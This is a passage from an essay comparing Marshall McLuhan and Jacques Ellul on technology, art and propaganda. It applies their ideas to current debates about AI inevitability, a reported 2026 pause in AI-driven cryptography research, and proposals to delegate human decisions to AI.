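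This hopeful reading has some basis. Christians speak of the mystical body, in which all believers are members of one body with Christ. Stevenson and Garland quote McLuhan as saying that this "becomes technologically a fact under electronic conditions". The centre's own evidence is his 1969 *Playboy* interview, but he ended it by saying that there were "grounds for both optimism and pessimism". *Yeats’ rough beast slouching toward Bethlehem* (McLuhan's New Sciences, 2024) reprints the closing lines, in which he says that the extension of consciousness by electric media could bring about the millennium (Christ's reign on earth) or the Anti-Christ. He considered such changes morally neutral in themselves.

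In 1964 McLuhan told the journalist Robert Fulford that he did not say whether the electric age was good or bad, and that to do so would be "meaningless and arrogant". In *Understanding Media*, he also leaves open whether the extension of consciousness will be "a good thing". Yet he writes in the same book that putting one's nerves outside the body creates a situation "of dread", and two years earlier, in *The Gutenberg Galaxy*, he had warned of "panic terrors" among people who did not understand what was happening to them. In a 1978 letter to the priest Pierre Babin, collected by Kuhns, he says that electronic man is "discarnate", or without a body, and has no private identity. He thought this inclined people towards totalitarian regimes and towards accepting the state as God, a view at least as dark as most of what Ellul wrote.

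Not everyone was convinced that McLuhan was neutral. The novelist Norman Mailer told him in a debate that he seemed to take "a great kindly pleasure" in describing an appalling electronic world. According to Stevenson and Garland, McLuhan answered by quoting Edmund Burke, who said he did not know how to indict a whole people. He thought it useless to argue over the rights and wrongs of television when Americans already watched it for hours every day and attempts to suppress a new medium had always failed.

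Stevenson and Garland argue that this neutral manner concealed fixed religious convictions. In June 1964, the month he wrote to Fulford, McLuhan told a reviewer that his natural preferences were "for the values of the literate world". He declined to judge the electric age as a whole, but he knew he would be sorry to lose those values. He had both hopes and fears throughout the 1960s, so it would be wrong to describe him as an early optimist who later became a pessimist.

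### Art, dialogue and refusal

Both men thought that people had to become aware of their situation before they could change it. McLuhan thought people notice an environment only when something contrasts with it. He called such a thing a counter-environment and expected artists to provide it. *The Mechanical Bride*, which he wrote before he used the term, shows how one might work. He took advertisements out of the magazines where people glanced at them and printed them beside his commentary, so that readers could examine how they worked.

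McLuhan used Ellul to support this idea. The passage on *Propaganda* in *From Cliché to Archetype* (1970), which Kuhns collects, begins with Ellul's observation that propaganda ends when dialogue begins. McLuhan then offers art as a remedy. He argues that propaganda, in his broad sense of a culture's whole way of life, "suppresses awareness", and that this makes the artist's counter-environments "indispensable to survival and freedom".

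Ellul would have had doubts about that change, at least in visual art. He thought that modern society absorbs even the most shocking images, and that people who watch a protest on a screen feel as if they had protested themselves. But he called Luis Buñuel's film *Land without Bread* "genuinely revolutionary", provided viewers took it as a picture of reality and not as the truth. For several years he led public discussions of films in Bordeaux, which suggests he thought a film could do some good if people talked about it afterwards. He also valued poetry for its ambiguity. McLuhan's models included James Joyce and T. S. Eliot, so the two men were probably closer on literature than on painting or film.

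Dialogue works against propaganda because a propagandist needs to predict how people will respond, and someone in a real conversation can object, ask an awkward question or change the subject. But a conversation involves only a few people. A work of art can reach far more, but they may only look at it.

In his later essays, Ellul added what he called an ethics of nonpower, in which people agree not to do everything they are capable of doing. The New Atlantis notes that he left it unclear how this would take effect. It is also hard to see how it could succeed, since Ellul held that people who keep to a less efficient method lose to those who adopt a better one. Those who practise nonpower must therefore be prepared to lose. Ellul thought Christians could accept this, because he expected a life of resistance to involve suffering and did not measure its worth by its results. His faith therefore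 has a practical role in his remedy, separate from the argument in "On Dialectic".

McLuhan had no comparable ethic of refusal. In *Marshall McLuhan*, a master's thesis at McGill University, the Marxist critic Fekete (1969) accuses him of preaching the opposite, a "neo-Thomist morality of submission and passive acceptance". Fekete argues that, on McLuhan's theory, people cannot choose not to be transformed by electric media, and that if technology shapes everyone's mind, nobody is to blame for the result. He also complains that McLuhan considers only how people relate to things, not how they relate to one another, and that this helps to justify existing forms of domination.

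McLuhan has a good reply to the charge of submission. Stevenson and Garland quote him as saying that "docile acceptance" of media has made them "prisons without walls" for the people who use them. They also report that he admitted disliking innovation and studying it mainly to limit the damage. These statements, along with his denial that anything is inevitable, show that he did not recommend passivity.

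The rest of Fekete's criticism is harder to answer. Fekete grants that McLuhan made people more aware of their technological environment, but people can be aware of it without knowing who has the power to change it. A viewer who understands what television does to family life still has no say in what a network broadcasts. McLuhan could reply that the viewer is free to turn the set off, but he also thought television changes the society around people who never watch it.

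## What the comparison says about controlling AI

Engineers call an AI agent autonomous when it acts without step-by-step instructions. Ellul used the word for the direction of technical development as a whole, and either kind of autonomy can exist without the other. NASA's Mars rovers steer themselves around rocks because a radio signal takes minutes to arrive from Earth, but Congress and NASA decide whether to build another one. Eighteenth-century spinning machines could do little without a worker beside them, yet in Ellul's account nobody directed the series of inventions they belonged to. If he is right, a company could have complete control of every AI agent it runs and still have no real choice about building more capable ones. Ellul and McLuhan have more to say about whether people can steer the development of AI, and whether they will notice what it does to them, than about how an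 engineer can keep control of an agent, which neither can explain.

### What writers on AI have taken from them

Cherow-O'Leary compares the two men and ends her article with AI, which she calls "a technology that McLuhan never mentioned". McLuhan may not have used the name, but he wrote about the idea. In the introduction to *Understanding Media*, he says that people are approaching their last extension, "the technological simulation of consciousness", which will extend the process of knowing to the whole of society. Her article opens with his remark, from *The Gutenberg Galaxy*, that the world has become "a computer, an electronic brain".

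In the 1964 passage, McLuhan describes another extension of a human faculty, not a separate mind with its own aims. On his theory, the main danger would be numbness. People who extend their judgement into a machine would stop noticing how little they judge for themselves, even if the machine did exactly what they asked.

Cherow-O'Leary writes that with AI "the medium is definitely the message", and she calls for a new commitment to media ethics because she thinks corporate control is leaving ethics behind. She also credits McLuhan with predicting the "inevitability of social change" from new media, which is hard to reconcile with his denials that anything is inevitable. Her closing pages do not mention Ellul, so she does not apply her comparison of the two men to AI.

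Ellul's readers have approached AI mostly through his theory of speech. The International Jacques Ellul Society's 2026 conference centred on *The Humiliation of the Word*, and at least nine of its papers concerned AI. Their abstracts give conclusions but little of the argument. Kurt Rolland, a doctoral student in theology who also designs AI systems, calls the output of language models an empty word, because no one is speaking or waiting for a reply. Nina Seron-Abouelfadil, who works on the philosophy of AI, makes an argument closer to *The Technological Society*. She says that developers built automatic sign-language interpreters without any input from deaf people, who then have to adapt to them.

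Luke Hartsock runs a company whose software handles about 25,000 customer conversations a month. He calls the training of language models "technique all the way down", but he believes firms can choose to build AI that augments human communication rather than replaces it. An Ellulian would ask what happens to such a firm when its competitors replace their staff with AI.

### The dispute over inevitability

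The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, think that firm would lose. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that tools that assist workers and agents that replace them are a false choice. They argue that each invention depends on earlier ones, in a "tech tree" that people discover rather than design. Like Ogburn and Thomas in 1922, they cite as evidence inventions that different people made independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, for example, found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil also point out that when Cortés reached Mexico, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over ten thousand years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials. They infer that there is often "only one efficient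 method" of solving a society's problems, and that certain technologies and social structures must therefore emerge whatever a culture prefers.

This is very close to Ellul's claim that the most efficient method leaves nothing to choose, and it combines autonomy with determinism. Barnett and colleagues are closer to Theobald on causes, since they attribute the pattern to physical constraints and economic incentives, including the fear of falling behind other nations. Ellul described necessity in the hope that readers would resist it, while Barnett and colleagues conclude that people should welcome full automation and speed it up.

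Their argument becomes more modest when they deal with counterexamples. They say that America could nearly give up nuclear power because coal and gas were adequate substitutes, and that nobody has cloned a human being because the advantages would take decades to arrive. Their remaining claim is that people cannot forgo a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. This is plausible, but much weaker than the claim that the future is already written. It is also hard to test unless someone measures the advantage beforehand, because a defender can always say that the advantage of a forgone technology was too small.

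Drago replied to the essay in *Technocalvinism*, where he rejects "total technological determinism" and argues that people can speed up some technologies relative to others. Jan Kulveit, who also replied, grants that humanity is not at present "a very coordinated agent", but objects that Mechanize ignores the possibility that humanity could become one.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a fuller alternative in *AI as normal technology* (2025). They reject determinism, "especially the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future", and regard AI as a tool that people can and should control. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and spreading those products through society, and argue that institutions slow the later stages. Electric power took nearly forty years to show up in productivity statistics, because factory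 owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers. They also cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now more than two years old, so the argument depends more on the historical cases.

The electrification of factories also supports Ellul's argument. Owners set the pace of change, but they ended up fitting the building, the work and the staff to the new source of power. Slow diffusion is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to transform society overnight. It gives people time to choose, but they may not use it to choose something different. McLuhan would add that people get used to the technology during those years. By the time its effects are plain, many may no longer see it as something they could have done without.

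### The pause in cryptography research

In late 2026 the US government tried to slow down one kind of AI research, an attempt that both theories need to explain. None of the writers above discusses it, so what follows is inferred from McLuhan's and Ellul's books and is not a published scholarly view.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said they had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and not published their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks, but they did not announce a pause in research. The next day, the journalist Jim VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration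 had asked the labs to pause and that it was unclear whether all of them had.

In *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, two unnamed sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking agency. One of them said Anthropic's pause had been in place since October, well before the request became public. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see significant findings first.

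An Ellulian would expect the pause to be brief, or the research to move wherever it is most useful to someone in power. A rule giving the NSA the first look would increase the state's power without ending the research. An Ellulian would also notice that every proposed remedy is another technique, whether a new encryption standard, a filter on a model or a system of clearances. Even the decision to pause depended on technicians, because the NSA, according to VandeHei, is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the leading models.

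The companies' compliance is harder to explain with Ellul's theory. Three rivals reportedly stopped a productive line of research at the government's request, before any formal rule required it. One source in Geo News said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only ninety days behind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions. If the logic of efficiency were as strong as Ellul believed, at least one company should have refused. But he accepted that governments can halt a development, and a few months are too short to show whether they can do more.

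Critics of the pause also expect it to fail. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), argues against slowing research because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Geo News quotes the security expert Christopher Soghoian as saying that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Both arguments are about rivals, so they support Theobald more directly than Ellul. An agreement between the United States and China to stop such research, with reliable inspection, would distinguish the two theories, because Theobald would expect it to hold, while Ellul, who denied that rivalry was the main cause, would expect the research to continue.

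In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition and tried to restrict its spread. The controls collapsed within five years as the software circulated over the internet, which Barnett and colleagues cite as evidence for inevitability. But anyone could copy an encryption program, whereas finding new weaknesses with AI takes a leading model and a great deal of computing power. The government therefore has fewer organisations to watch this time and may succeed for longer, at least until foreign laboratories catch up.

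Ellul's ethics of nonpower would be stricter than the pause. A laboratory that followed it would stop looking for ways to break encryption, even if others then found them first. The NSA's proposals fall short of this because the agency would keep the power it asked companies not to use. Nonpower is also hard to defend here. Its followers accept losses of their own, but if a laboratory stops testing encryption, the losses may fall on people who rely on encryption to protect their bank accounts and messages and who have not agreed to the sacrifice.

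A McLuhanite would begin with the encryption itself, which people use whenever they pay a bill online and almost never think about. *Laws of Media* (1988), by McLuhan and his son Eric, proposes four questions to ask of any medium: what it enhances, what it makes obsolete, what it brings back from the past, and what it becomes when pushed to an extreme. AI that searches for mathematical weaknesses enhances the work of the cryptographer and makes older encryption obsolete. It may bring back the time when code-breaking was largely done in secret by governments. At the extreme, a method of testing codes becomes a method of breaking them. These answers show a change that is easy to miss if one asks only which code is at risk. They do not settle whether to pause, and they could have been much the same whatever the government had done.

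McLuhan's theory does predict that people will act differently once they perceive the danger. Events partly support this. After the NSA's public warning on 2 December, Google and the software organisation Mozilla sped up their move to stronger encryption, and Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own change forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. But Anthropic and OpenAI's old timetable counts against him, because both companies had planned to take years to adopt standards that already existed and that they knew they would have to adopt. McLuhan could say that they knew of the danger without really perceiving it, but if he defines perception by whether people act, his prediction can't be proved wrong.

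McLuhan would probably recommend publicity, since he thought people could avoid effects they foresaw. In this case, a full explanation of the weakness would also help attackers. The two companies disclosed that weaknesses existed but withheld the methods, which seems a sensible compromise, but it let a small group decide when the public would find out. According to VandeHei, the government and the laboratories had discussed the problem privately since the summer. Gerrie's proposal that the people affected by a technology should share in decisions about it would be very hard to carry out when even the existence of the problem is secret. Fekete's complaint about McLuhan also applies, because a bank customer who learns of the weakness can't replace the bank's encryption.

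The case is also awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold that the risks of AI come mainly from its deployment and that the speed of progress in AI methods is therefore not directly relevant to its impact. Here, discoveries made with unreleased models led companies to change their plans. Slow diffusion was also a disadvantage, because an attacker may need only one discovery while defenders have to replace encryption on many systems. Narayanan and Kapoor's general advice to make society more resilient still fits this case, where it would include replacing weak encryption early.

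### Handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about a different kind of control. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, supported keeping humans in charge. According to Newsweek, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car.

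This is a question about delegation, and people can delegate a decision to something that has no autonomy in either sense, such as a fixed scoring formula that an official always follows. Ellul wrote in *The Humiliation of the Word* that "a computer must never, ever be accepted as an ultimate reason", and he would have doubted that Amodei's distinction could hold for long. He thought that technicians largely make the decisions they prepare. If so, an AI system that only drafts options for a minister may already be making the minister's decisions.

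McLuhan's executive never decided to obey his clock. People may hand over decisions to AI in the same way, through many small conveniences, without anyone proposing it. One could look for this by checking how often officials overrule an AI system's recommendations, though a low rate might only mean that the recommendations are good. It would be more worrying if the officials could no longer explain, without consulting the system, why they had agreed.
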